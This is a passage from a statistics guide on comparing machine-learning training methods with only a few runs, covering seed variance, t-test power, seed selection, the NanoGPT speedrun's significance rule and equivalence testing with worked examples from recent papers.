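| 1 | 30 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.93 |
| 170 | 1 | 6.2 |

The optimum is flat, so a researcher who does not know the ICC loses almost nothing by choosing one or two unlearning runs. Of the designs in the table, only the one that uses the whole budget on a single network is much worse than the optimum.

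The number of trained networks needed for a given precision varies widely between methods. For a 95% interval two points wide on forget accuracy when removing a whole class, Lanyon and colleagues calculate an average of 184 networks for UNSIR and 1,749 for the corrected SSD. They calculate only one for Random Labels, because its forget accuracy was almost the same every time. The calculation uses a normal approximation, which they warn may be unreliable for accuracies near 0 or 100%.

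These counts apply to a single method's score. If two unlearning methods start from the same trained networks, each network is a block, and the variance of the average gap between the methods is again (τ² + 2σ²/S)/P, where P is now the number of trained networks and S is the number of unlearning runs of each method on each network. If the two methods' scores rise and fall together across networks, a comparison could need far fewer networks than the counts suggest.

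Smaller checks in two other settings gave similar results. For a system that ranks search results, outcomes varied much more across ten training seeds than across ten unlearning seeds on one trained model. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model that had learned a set of invented facts, some unlearning methods covered nearly the whole range of possible outcomes across five training seeds. Each of those fine-tuning runs took about ten minutes, so compute time is a weak reason for using only one training seed.

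### Choosing between classes and seeds as the unit

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) treated the forgotten class as the unit of analysis. It tested whether SalUn, an unlearning method, benefits from updating only the weights it calculates to be important rather than a random set of the same size. On CIFAR-10, each version forgot each of the ten classes in turn with three seeds, giving 30 runs per version. The paper averaged the three seeds for each class and ran paired tests on the ten class differences rather than on 30. The forgotten class remained recoverable from the network's internal features at nearly the same rate in both versions (93.2% and 93.9%).

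In a CIFAR-100 experiment on forgetting ten of the 100 classes, the recovery rate varied between classes with a standard deviation of about 13 points. Settling the comparison on this measure would take an estimated 40 classes.

Habbati and colleagues used the same three seeds for every class, so their design is crossed, and a test across classes does not account for any seed effect on the gap that all the classes share. This is unlikely to matter on CIFAR-10, where SalUn's ten-class average had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across the seeds. On CIFAR-100 the standard deviation was 5.4 points. Some of that variation may cancel in the gap between the two versions, but the test across classes cannot measure what remains.

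Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used the training seed as the unit of analysis instead. They took snapshots of a language model at 37 stages of its development and trained each one further with random rewards, using the same eight seeds every time. None of the 200 runs from the 25 earlier snapshots finished with at least 50% accuracy on arithmetic problems, compared with 15 of the 96 runs from the 12 later ones. For each seed, they averaged the results across the snapshots in each phase, which left eight pairs for comparing the phases. They note that this accounts for the reuse of seeds and limits the conclusion to the snapshots they studied.

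In the later phase, the eight averages range from 5.7% to 32.0%, so a single seed can be very misleading even when it covers 12 snapshots. Mao and colleagues also scored every run on 200 questions, and they point out that these are not equivalent to 200 independent training seeds.

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) applies the same rule to image generators. It compares ways of supplying rewards during training, with five training seeds for each. It averages the difference between two methods over the test prompts within each seed, then computes the standard error from the five averages. The comparison therefore has five observations and four degrees of freedom.

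## What can a t-test on three to ten trials show?

With three to ten trials, the gap between two methods has to be very large to reach significance, because the t distribution's critical values are high when there are few degrees of freedom.

### How large the gap has to be

A paired test reaches p = 0.05 when the t statistic equals t(n − 1), the multiplier for n − 1 degrees of freedom, so the smallest significant gap is t(n − 1)/√n standard deviations of the difference. For an unpaired test with n runs of each method, the smallest significant gap is t(2n − 2) × √(2/n) standard deviations of a single run.

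| Trials | Paired, p = 0.05 | Paired, p = 0.01 | Unpaired, p = 0.05 | Unpaired, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 5.73 | 2.27 | 3.76 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 2.92 | 1.73 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 2.06 | 1.46 | 2.12 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 1.29 |

The paired column is in standard deviations of the difference between the two methods' scores, and the unpaired column is in standard deviations of a single run. If the two methods' scores are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the difference is √2 times that of a single run, so the paired threshold of 2.48 at three trials equals 3.51 run standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.8, it equals 1.57 run standard deviations.

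*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. The accuracies had a mean of 90.02% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If two methods both had that standard deviation, their mean accuracies would have to differ by 0.52 points to reach p = 0.05 in an unpaired t-test with three runs each, by 0.34 points with five and by 0.22 points with ten.

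The table gives thresholds for the observed gap. If the true gap equaled the threshold, the test would detect it only between half and two thirds of the time.

### The chance of detecting a real gain

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the total spread of scores was about as large as the typical published improvement, so a true gap of one standard deviation across runs is realistic. The table shows the power to detect that gap, and one twice as large, at the 0.05 level, assuming normal scores and equal variances.

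| True gap (run standard deviations) | Trials | Unpaired | Paired, ρ = 0 | Paired, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.66 | over 0.99 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

With three unpaired runs of each method, a researcher would miss a typical real improvement about five times in six. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 17 runs of each method, and detecting a gap half that size takes 64. Pairing the runs greatly reduces the number needed if the paired results are strongly correlated, but that usually requires each pair to share a class permutation or data split.

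In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two versions of a reinforcement-learning algorithm on making a simulated robot run, first with five seeds each and then with ten. One version explored by adding noise to the robot's actions and the other by adding noise to the network's weights. With five seeds, the average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The gap of 1,382 is about 1.17 run standard deviations, short of the 1.46 in the table, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1.

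They then treated the observed gap as the true one and calculated the chance of missing it as 0.51 with five seeds and 0.19 with ten. Those figures use a one-sided threshold. For the two-sided test that gave p = 0.1, the chance is nearly two thirds with five seeds and about 0.3 with ten.

With ten seeds each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323 and the standard deviations 1,086 and 1,454. The test statistic is therefore

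t = 1,633 / √(1,086²/10 + 1,454²/10) = 2.85,

with 16.7 degrees of freedom, which gives a two-sided p of about 0.011. Colas and colleagues print 0.0037, which does not follow from their means and standard deviations even for a one-sided test (0.006). The difference is still significant at 0.05, but not at 0.01.

In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) trained vision networks on computer-generated scenes chosen to be difficult, then searched for the scene on which each network did worst. In one task, estimating surface angles, their method had an average worst error of 27 degrees over five seeds, compared with 37 to 43 degrees for three of the baselines. None of these differences was significant (p = 0.056, 0.15 and 0.15), because one of the five seeds had a worst error of 44.3 degrees.

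They then ran a replication with fifteen seeds, and every comparison gave p ≤ 0.002. To find out why the first experiment had failed, they resampled the five-seed results 4,000 times with a true 1.5-fold difference built in. The test detected the difference with probability 0.33 at five seeds, 0.69 at ten and 0.84 at fifteen. They used a rank test, so these figures do not carry over exactly to a t-test, and the simulation also reflects anything unusual about the original five seeds.

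### Estimating the spread from a few runs

If scores are normal, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution, where n is the number of runs, s is the estimated standard deviation and σ is the true one. With three runs, the 95% interval for σ runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. With five it runs from 0.60 to 2.9 times, and with ten from 0.69 to 1.8 times. If a paper reports a standard deviation of "± 0.2" from three runs, the 95% interval for the true value is about 0.1 to 1.3.

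Small estimates of σ are also common. With three values, the probability that s is less than a fraction f of σ is 1 − e^(−f²), so s is less than half of σ 22% of the time and less than a quarter of it about 6% of the time. Since t has s in its denominator, a small s can produce a tiny p-value from an ordinary gap. The high multiplier at three trials allows for this on average, but a reader looking at one result cannot tell whether s is small because the measurement is precise or because of chance.

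Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan (2026), in *Train, Test, Re-evaluate*, used paired t-tests with three seeds per method to compare hand detectors for a safety camera at an industrial saw. Adding computer-edited images of gloved and tattooed hands, then finishing the training on real photographs, raised the detection score by 8.7 points, with p = 0.071. On a stricter score, one training schedule beat another by only 1.7 points, with p = 0.012. The smaller gain had the lower p-value because it varied less across seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points compared with about 4.2 for the larger gain.

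The standard deviation of 0.3 points is the smallest of the 16 implied by their results, and the next smallest is 1.1. With a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the gain of 1.7 would have p = 0.12. The three differences may be that consistent, but three trials are too few to tell this from chance.

To compensate for the low power, Bhardwaj and colleagues also report Cohen's d, here the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. They advise readers to treat a d above 0.8 as a large effect even when p is above 0.05. But with three pairs, d is just t/√3, so it adds no information to the p-value. Two equally good methods would give a d beyond ±0.8 in 30% of such experiments, and beyond ±1.2, which they call "very large", in 17%.

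A poor estimate of the spread can also lead to the wrong sample size for the next experiment. In a simulated example, Colas and colleagues needed 17 seeds to detect a gap of 0.9 standard deviations with 80% power. If a five-seed pilot had underestimated the standard deviation by 40%, which they consider plausible, they would have calculated that they needed only 7. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot.

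When earlier measurements of the spread exist, a researcher can set a threshold even for single runs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, did this for sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's internal activity into simpler features. Chanin scored one finished autoencoder five times on each benchmark with different seeds. The difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of s√2, and the five measurements leave four degrees of freedom, so the threshold is

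2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93 s.

On the least noisy benchmarks, two autoencoders' scores must differ by at least 0.004 to 0.008 for the difference to be significant. On one of the noisiest, they must differ by at least 0.083, which is nearly as large as the average score of 0.094.

The threshold covers only noise in evaluating one trained network, so it can show that two finished autoencoders score differently but not that one training method is better. Chanin also trained four variants of one autoencoder design with three seeds each, and on nine benchmark settings the best variant was different for each seed. The paper's thresholds for averages over several evaluations are miscalculated. Chanin's formula, the same one used for the unpaired column of the first table, gives 2.27 s for three evaluations and 1.46 s for five, but the paper states 1.6 s and 1.0 s. These lower thresholds would make many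 differences look significant when they are not.

### Why significant gains are too large

If a test has low power, a real gain becomes significant mainly when chance has enlarged it. Suppose an unpaired test compares two methods whose true gap is one standard deviation across runs. Among the experiments that significantly favour the better method, the average observed gap is 1.95 times the true gap with three runs per method, 1.66 times with five and 1.30 times with ten. If the true gap is two standard deviations, the average observed gap with three runs is 1.26 times the true gap.

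When the true gap is small, a significant result can also favour the worse method. With a gap of half a standard deviation and three runs per method, the power is 8%, and this happens in about one significant result in eleven.

A significant gain from three or five runs is therefore likely to shrink when someone repeats the experiment. Gains that were not significant at first don't have this bias, and the two experiments above are consistent with this. Nugent and Deng's method reduced the worst error by a factor of 1.63 compared with ordinary training in the first experiment and 1.62 in the replication. The gap that Colas and colleagues measured grew from 1,382 to 1,633.

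### Why three runs cannot test normality

Deep-learning results sometimes break the t-test's assumption of normality because a few runs fail. In Nugent and Deng's replication, two of the fifteen seeds had a worst error above 40 degrees, while the median was 24.5. If that is the true failure rate, a researcher who runs three seeds has a 65% chance of seeing no failure, and one who runs ten still has a 24% chance. The scores would then have a small standard deviation and an average that makes the method look better than it is. A normality test would not detect this, because the failures are missing from the data.

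Colas and colleagues estimated how much non-normal scores distort the false-positive rate. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of a single algorithm and tested for a difference, so every significant result was a false positive. With small samples, the false-positive rate of Welch's test was slightly above the nominal 5%. They attribute the excess to scores that seemed to fall into two clusters, and suggest a significance threshold below 0.05.

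Their paper also contains a false positive from a real experiment. In the opening example, two groups of five seeds running the same code differed with p = 0.031 and barely overlapping confidence intervals.

### Testing against one published score

Many papers run the new method several times and compare it with a single score for the baseline. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *REALGUARD* for safety filters, which are models that decide whether a request to a chatbot or its reply is harmful. They trained their filter three times at each of three sizes and tested the average at each size against the score of an existing filter of the same size, GuardReasoner. The gains were 1.21, 1.76 and 0.96 points, with t statistics of 12.6, 15.6 and 14.1. Each p-value was 0.012 after correction for the three tests.

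This is a one-sample t-test, which treats GuardReasoner's score as a fixed number. If the claim is about training methods, that score is one draw from a distribution and has its own error. If GuardReasoner's training varies as much from run to run as the new filter's, the standard error doubles from σ/√3 to σ√(1/3 + 1), and the t statistics fall to 6.3, 7.8 and 7.1. With two degrees of freedom, the corrected p-values become 0.048, just under the threshold. If GuardReasoner's standard deviation were twice the new filter's, none of the three gains would be significant.

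The new filters also started from GuardReasoner's trained weights, so all three runs at each size share the effects of chance in that one network's training. Each size therefore has only one block, as in unlearning experiments that start from a single trained network. Liu and colleagues state that they treat each checkpoint's score as a fixed reference, and the test is valid for that narrower question. It gives good evidence that their extra training improves these three networks, but it can't show how much that training would improve a newly trained GuardReasoner.

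### What the test cannot correct

A p-value assumes that the researcher chose the seeds, the number of runs and the comparison before seeing any results. Readers cannot check this from the final scores alone.

Choosing which seeds to report after seeing their results inflates a method's score. Picard's 10,000 accuracies ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a spread of 1.82 points from the seed alone. Fine-tuning larger pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each gave ranges of about 0.4 to 0.5 points, which Picard describes as enough to support publication in computer vision. Choosing among far fewer seeds also matters. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Reporting the best three of ten raises the average by 1.07 standard deviations, as much as a typical real improvement, and also makes the scores look more consistent.

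Picard argues that much of this selection is unintentional. Every small change to a model during development also redraws its randomness, so keeping the changes that help amounts to a search over seeds. Reviewers who prefer higher scores then select again among thousands of submissions. Picard did not measure how much this selection raises published results. The usual protection is to finish the method before drawing new seeds for the test.

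Adding runs until the result is significant raises the chance of a false positive. If a researcher tests after five runs of each method, and adds five more and tests again whenever p is not below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 8% when the methods are equally good. With further tests after 15, 20 and 25 runs, it is about 14%, and a researcher who keeps adding runs indefinitely will eventually get a significant result. A researcher who plans two tests can keep the overall chance below 5% by requiring p below 0.025 at each. Nugent and Deng reported the five-seed result and the fifteen-seed replication side by side, so readers can see that the second experiment followed a failed first one.

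*Making many comparisons.* If m independent tests each compare equally good methods at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^m, or 56% for 16 tests. Colas and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's version, which Liu and colleagues used, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both corrections remain valid when the tests share runs.

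Bhardwaj and colleagues made 16 tests and mention no correction for multiple testing. Five had p below 0.05, but only two remain significant under Holm's procedure, both showing that training on edited images alone is much worse than training on real ones. The 1.7-point gain with p = 0.012 is no longer significant. Correction makes significance especially hard to reach with few trials. For 16 paired tests, Bonferroni correction raises the mean difference needed for significance from 2.48 to 10.3 standard deviations of the difference with three trials, but only from 0.72 to about 1.3 with ten.

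### The NanoGPT speedrun

These problems also arise in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest with an explicit statistical rule. Contestants try to train a small language model to a validation loss (a measure of prediction error) of 3.28 nats as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

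Loss varies between runs, so one lucky run could set a record. According to *modded nanogpt*, a copy of the project's README from early 2025, contestants must therefore submit enough run logs to show at p < 0.01 that their mean loss is at most 3.28. This calls for a one-sided, one-sample t-test. A fixed reference is correct here because the organisers set the 3.28 target, so it has no error of its own. Extra runs reduce the required margin. The average must be at least 4.0 standard deviations below the target with three runs, 1.7 with five and 0.9 with ten.

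A submission from May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), reports ten runs with a mean loss of 3.27865 and a standard deviation of 0.00105. The test gives

t = (3.28 − 3.27865) / (0.00105/√10) = 4.07,

and a one-sided p of 0.0014 with nine degrees of freedom, so the submission satisfies the rule. The write-up calls this a Welch test and prints it beside the improvement in loss over the previous record's code. That comparison is a different one. The old code averaged 3.27941 over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.00145, so Welch's t is only 1.3 and p about 0.2. The record does not depend on it, because the contest rewards speed. On the same machines, the new code was 0.55 seconds faster, with t = 7.6.

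The rule limits the risk for each submission, but contestants make many attempts. This team worked through a couple of dozen ideas, and METR points out that failed attempts do not appear in the record history. A method whose true mean loss is exactly 3.28 passes 1% of the time. With 24 independent attempts at that mean loss, the chance of at least one pass is 21%. Most failed ideas fall well short of the target, so the real risk is lower.

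The contest does push successful methods towards the boundary, though, because a contestant whose model beats the target comfortably can shorten training until the margin is nearly gone, as this team did when it cut 30 steps. When the team ran the previous record's code ten times, the mean was only 1.3 standard errors below 3.28, with a one-sided p just over 0.1, so those runs would not have qualified. This may be partly because the team's hardware differed from the official machines.

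The number of attempts matters more when research is automated. Prime Intellect, a company that runs AI agents on the speedrun, describes a separate track for optimisers in which results must pass a statistical noise floor "to prevent seed hacking". If agents made 1,000 attempts at the boundary, about ten would pass a threshold of p < 0.01 by chance.

OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a similar contest in 2026, adds a minimum margin. Its rules page, *record submissions*, requires evidence at p < 0.01 that a submission improves on the best score by at least 0.005 nats, and says that searching for lucky seeds may lead to disqualification. The margin makes a false record much less likely, because a method that only equals the current best would have to beat it by 0.005 nats by chance as well as pass the test. However, real improvements smaller than the margin do not count, no matter how many runs support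 them.

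## Does a non-significant difference show that two methods perform equally well?

A non-significant difference does not show that two methods perform equally well, because an experiment with few runs usually gives a non-significant result even when one method is better. With three runs of each method, an unpaired t-test gives a p-value above 0.05 in 95% of experiments if the methods are equal, and in 84% if they differ by one standard deviation across runs. A non-significant result therefore hardly helps to tell these cases apart. On the invented scores for five class permutations, the unpaired test gave p = 0.6 even though B beat A on every permutation.

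Medicine has the same problem. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. According to a calculation reported with the trial, it needed 1,800 patients, but the researchers enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five found a significant effect, but the combined data showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

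In machine learning, the same mistake is often a claim that a new method performs "on par" with a baseline, based on two or three runs of each.

### Reversing the burden of proof

An ordinary t-test starts by assuming that the methods are equal, so noisy results and few runs help a researcher who hopes to find no difference. An *equivalence test* starts by assuming instead that the methods differ by enough to matter, so noise and small samples make it harder to claim equality. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) traces the approach to drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

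The researcher first fixes a margin δ, the smallest gap that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least δ in one direction or the other. The usual procedure, *two one-sided tests* (TOST), checks each direction separately. If d is the observed gap and SE its standard error, the two statistics are

t₁ = (d + δ)/SE and t₂ = (d − δ)/SE.

A large positive t₁ rules out a gap of −δ or below, and a large negative t₂ rules out a gap of +δ or above. If both tests reject at the 0.05 level, the researcher can claim equivalence within the margin. The overall p-value is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

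In the invented example with five shared seeds, B beat A by 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.195. With a margin of one point,

t₁ = (0.5 + 1)/0.195 = 7.7 and t₂ = (0.5 − 1)/0.195 = −2.56.

With the paired test's four degrees of freedom, the one-sided p-values are 0.0008 and 0.031, so the methods are equivalent within one point.

A confidence interval gives the same answer in one step. The methods are equivalent at the 0.05 level exactly when the 90% interval for the gap lies inside the margin. With four degrees of freedom, the multiplier for a 90% interval is 2.13, so the interval is 0.5 ± 2.13 × 0.195, or 0.08 to 0.92. This lies inside the margin of ±1 point. With a margin of ±0.75 points, the upper end would fall outside and the p-value would be 0.13.

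The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error in one tail. Running two tests does not raise the error rate, because one method cannot be both better and worse than the other by the margin δ. If B's true advantage is exactly δ, equivalence is falsely claimed only when the upper test wrongly rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time.

An equivalence test and an ordinary test can both be significant on the same data. The unpaired analysis of the same example gives p = 0.033 for a difference and p = 0.017 for equivalence within one point, so B is better than A, but by less than a point. Lakens lists the four possible combinations of outcomes, and Knopov and Shvai found all of them when they applied a one-point margin to pairs of trained networks.

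| Comparison | Pairs | Gap (points) | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Equivalent within one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two optimisers, CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.02 | −0.80 to 0.77 | No | Yes |
| Two learning rates, MNLI | 25 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| Two learning rates, RTE | 25 | 9.83 | 7.37 to 12.29 | Yes | No |
| Two lengths of pretraining, RTE | 5 | 4.04 | −1.34 to 9.43 | No | No |

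The last comparison is inconclusive. An ordinary test would show no significant difference between the two pretraining lengths, but the data are compatible with a nine-point gap.

### Two runs per method

Knopov and Shvai developed their protocol after an equivalence test failed in an earlier study by Knopov. In that study, Knopov trained an energy-based image model, which both classifies images and scores how familiar they look, in two ways with two seeds each. Knopov measured performance by AUROC, averaged over five collections of unfamiliar images. AUROC is the probability that the network scores a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one.

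The averages were 0.7022 and 0.7079, a gap of less than 0.006, but the equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave p = 0.33. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the allowed range of −0.01 to 0.01. It was this wide because Welch's formula gave only 1.2 degrees of freedom.

Even if the two averages had been identical, the interval would have been too wide to fit inside ±0.01. The standard deviation across runs was about 0.008, so the standard error of the difference between two averages of two runs each is also about 0.008. With the pooled test's two degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.92, so the interval extends 0.023 either side of the estimate. The test could succeed only if each method's runs happened to be unusually close together. In simulations with the same spread, it showed equivalence about 3% of the time when the methods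 were truly equal.

For a true gap of zero, Knopov and Shvai give a formula for the number of runs per method. At 80% power it is

n ≥ 2s²(1.645 + 1.282)²/δ², or about 17.1 × (s/δ)²,

where s is the run standard deviation. The value 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate. The value 1.282 leaves 10% on each side, since the interval can miss the margin at either end. With s = 0.008 and δ = 0.01 the formula gives 11 runs, and a correction for small samples raises it to 12. Because the margin enters as a square, a margin of 0.005 requires 45 runs per method.

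Even 12 runs are enough only if the true gap between the methods is zero. If it were the observed 0.0056, a test with 12 runs would show equivalence 36% of the time, and 80% power would take about 42 runs. The estimate of s is also imprecise because it comes from four runs, so the number needed could be anywhere from four per method to thousands.

Ruling out a performance gap of one standard deviation across runs, about the size of a typical published improvement, takes about 18 runs per method. Ruling out a gap half that size takes 70 runs per method, according to Lakens's sample-size table.

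### A check on real training runs

The formula assumes that scores are normally distributed. Knopov and Shvai tested it on real scores from a public collection of 1,000 small networks that differ only in their seed. The networks' CIFAR-10 accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.36 points and a heavy lower tail. The worst tenth are at least two points below the median, and the worst is eight points below.

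Knopov and Shvai repeatedly drew two separate groups of networks trained with the same method, so the true gap was zero, and ran the equivalence test on them. For a one-point margin, the formula gives 33 runs per group, and with that many runs the test found equivalence 80% of the time, as intended. For a margin of 1.73 points, it gives 12 runs per group, and the test found equivalence 79% of the time. With five runs per group and the wider margin, the formula predicted a rate of 12%, but the actual rate was 38%, because small groups seldom contain a bad seed and so their measured variability tends to be too low.

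Adding the equivalence margin to one group's scores made the methods differ by just enough to matter, so any finding of equivalence was false. The test made this error in at most 5.5% of the draws. This protection against false claims can fail if a small fraction of runs breaks down completely.

They also applied the test to their same-seed comparisons of optimisers and activation functions. With all ten pairs, both comparisons showed equivalence within one point (p = 0.024 and 0.021). They then ran the paired test on every subset of three pairs and found equivalence in 3% of the subsets for the optimisers and 7% for the activation functions. With subsets of five pairs, the shares were 7% and 9%.

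Using fewer pairs fails because the interval is too wide. The differences between the two optimisers have a standard deviation of about 1.35 points, so the 90% interval extends about 2.3 points either side of the estimate with three pairs and about 0.8 points with ten.

Three pairs can be enough to show equivalence when the differences vary little. For the two learning rates on MNLI, 67% of the three-pair subsets and 99% of the five-pair subsets were enough to show equivalence within one point. On RTE, where the standard deviation across runs is 6.1 points, showing equivalence within one point would take 636 runs per method, and showing it within five points would take 27.

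### Why a pilot experiment is often too small a guide

The formula needs the run standard deviation, which researchers usually estimate from a pilot. Knopov and Shvai tested this approach on the 1,000 networks, with a target of 80% power. They drew five pilot runs per method, put the pilot's standard deviation into the formula, and then drew new runs for the final test.

| Margin | How the spread was obtained | Runs per method (median) | Total runs, with pilot (mean) | Certified equivalent |
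|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 points | All 1,000 runs | 12 | 24 | 79% |
| 1.73 points | Pilot estimate | 9 | 34 | 66% |
| 1.73 points | Upper bound from pilot | 14 | 50 | 80% |
| 1 point | All 1,000 runs | 33 | 66 | 80% |
| 1 point | Pilot estimate | 24 | 77 | 60% |
| 1 point | Upper bound from pilot | 39 | 121 | 78% |

About two thirds of the pilots led to a final experiment that was too small. One reason is that a variance estimated from a few runs is more often too low than too high, since a few very high estimates balance many low ones. Even with normal scores, this would make more than half of the pilots underestimate the variance. The other reason is that pilots often miss the lower tail of the scores. Ten runs include none of the worst 5% of seeds 60% of the time. Pilots that overestimate the spread do not make up for the lost power, because an oversized experiment can raise power only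 from 80% towards 100%, while an undersized one can lower it much further.

The remedy is to use an upper confidence bound on the pilot variance instead of the estimate. Knopov and Shvai used the 80% bound, which is about 1.7 times the estimated variance for two groups of five runs. This restored the power almost to its target but required about 1.5 times as many runs in total. They excluded the pilot runs from the final test because reusing them would make the number of runs depend on the data being tested. They also advise using at least five runs per method, even when the formula gives a smaller number.

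### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the smallest gap that would change a decision. In the energy-based comparison, the newer training method was more complicated, and Knopov and Shvai judged that an AUROC gain below 0.01 would not justify the extra work. They acknowledge that the original study chose this margin during analysis, whereas their protocol requires choosing it in advance.

The margin can also be set as a fraction of a known improvement. *Learned but Not Read* (2026), which studies models that predict where people look in an image, uses 20% of the gain from another change. The paper calls this margin exploratory because the gain was measured on the same test set.

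Margins that depend on noise or on the budget are harder to defend. Habbati and colleagues set theirs at 5 points, slightly above the spread between seeds, but that spread shows only what a single run can detect, and basing the margin on it makes the test more lenient for noisier methods. Lakens allows researchers without a better criterion to use the smallest gap they can detect within their budget. Such a test can rule out large gaps, but the margin isn't based on which gaps matter.

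Whether two methods count as equivalent can depend on the margin chosen. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares language models that route each piece of text to different sub-networks. With a margin of 0.02 in loss, five of ten pairs of designs were equivalent, and with 0.03 all ten were. Retraining one design with another seed changed its loss by 0.013, which is not much less than the 0.02 margin.

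A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the interval can always claim equivalence, for example by choosing a margin of 0.51 for a 90% interval from −0.2 to 0.5 (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018, *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*). Campbell and Gustafson argue that the margin need not be set before the data are collected, as long as it is independent of the data. For instance, the US Food and Drug Administration used the standard margin for insulins to accept an inhaled insulin as no worse than its comparator, although the company had not specified a margin.

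A margin fixed in advance can still be unreasonable. Two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met their planned margin of 2 percentage points, but FDA advisers judged it too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly because of concerns about liver damage. Because researchers have an incentive to choose wide margins, Campbell and Gustafson recommend that an independent party set them.

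### Are margins arbitrary?

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, object that many applications have no natural margin, and that an expert's choice does not supply one. For example, there is no sharp cutoff that makes an accuracy gap of 0.9 points negligible and one of 1.1 points important. They propose reporting the smallest margin that the data support. In the five-seed example, this is 0.92 points, the end of the 90% interval farther from zero. The researcher would report with 95% confidence that the gap is below 0.92 points, and readers could judge whether that is small enough.

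Critics reply that this is not a test, because the researcher fits the margin to the data and the data therefore always pass. An identical second experiment would confirm the fitted margin only about half the time. Koobs and Koning answer that the bound should be judged by its use in decisions. Anyone whose losses grow with the gap can use the bound to limit the loss, while a test at a fixed margin is enough only if the decision depends solely on whether the gap exceeds that margin. The guarantee holds for a confidence level chosen in advance. To let readers choose the level afterwards, Koobs and Koning replace p-values with *e-values*, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

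*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a paper on language models that grade other models' output, reports similar bounds, which it calls exclusion bounds rather than proof of equivalence. For one replication, the bound was 0.43 standard deviations. The paper considers this too wide to support a null result, so it treats the comparison as inconclusive.

When comparing training methods, researchers can address most of the objection to choosing an equivalence margin by reporting the 90% interval, since readers can then apply whatever margin suits their decision. Researchers still need a margin to plan the experiment, because the number of runs depends on it.

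## Do rank, permutation or bootstrap tests do better with few trials?

With three to five trials, rank, permutation and bootstrap tests seldom do better than the t-test, though researchers often switch to them when they doubt that their scores are normally distributed. With three trials, rank and permutation tests cannot reach p = 0.05 however large the gain, and bootstrap intervals are so narrow that they produce many false positives.

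### Counting rearrangements

The *sign-flip test* assumes that the paired differences are independent and that, if the methods are equally good, they are distributed symmetrically around zero, so a difference of +1.0 is as likely as −1.0. The test averages the differences under every combination of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

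In the invented example with five class permutations, B's gains on the first three were 1.0, 0.8 and 1.4. A sign-flip permutation test compares their sum, 3.2, with the sums from all eight combinations of signs, which are ±3.2, ±1.6, ±1.2 and ±0.4. Two of the eight are at least as extreme as 3.2, so p = 2/8 = 0.25. Gains a hundred times larger would give the same p-value. With n pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ. All five class permutations together give that minimum, 0.0625, whereas the paired t-test gave 0.002.

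The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* replaces the sizes of the differences with their ranks, adds up the ranks of the positive differences, and compares the total with the totals for all 2ⁿ sign combinations. It has the same floor on its p-value and, as Williams notes, also assumes symmetry. Ranking limits the effect of an outlier. When one of the five gains in the example grew from 1.2 to 6.0 points, the t-test's p-value rose to 0.13, but the signed-rank p-value stayed at 0.0625.

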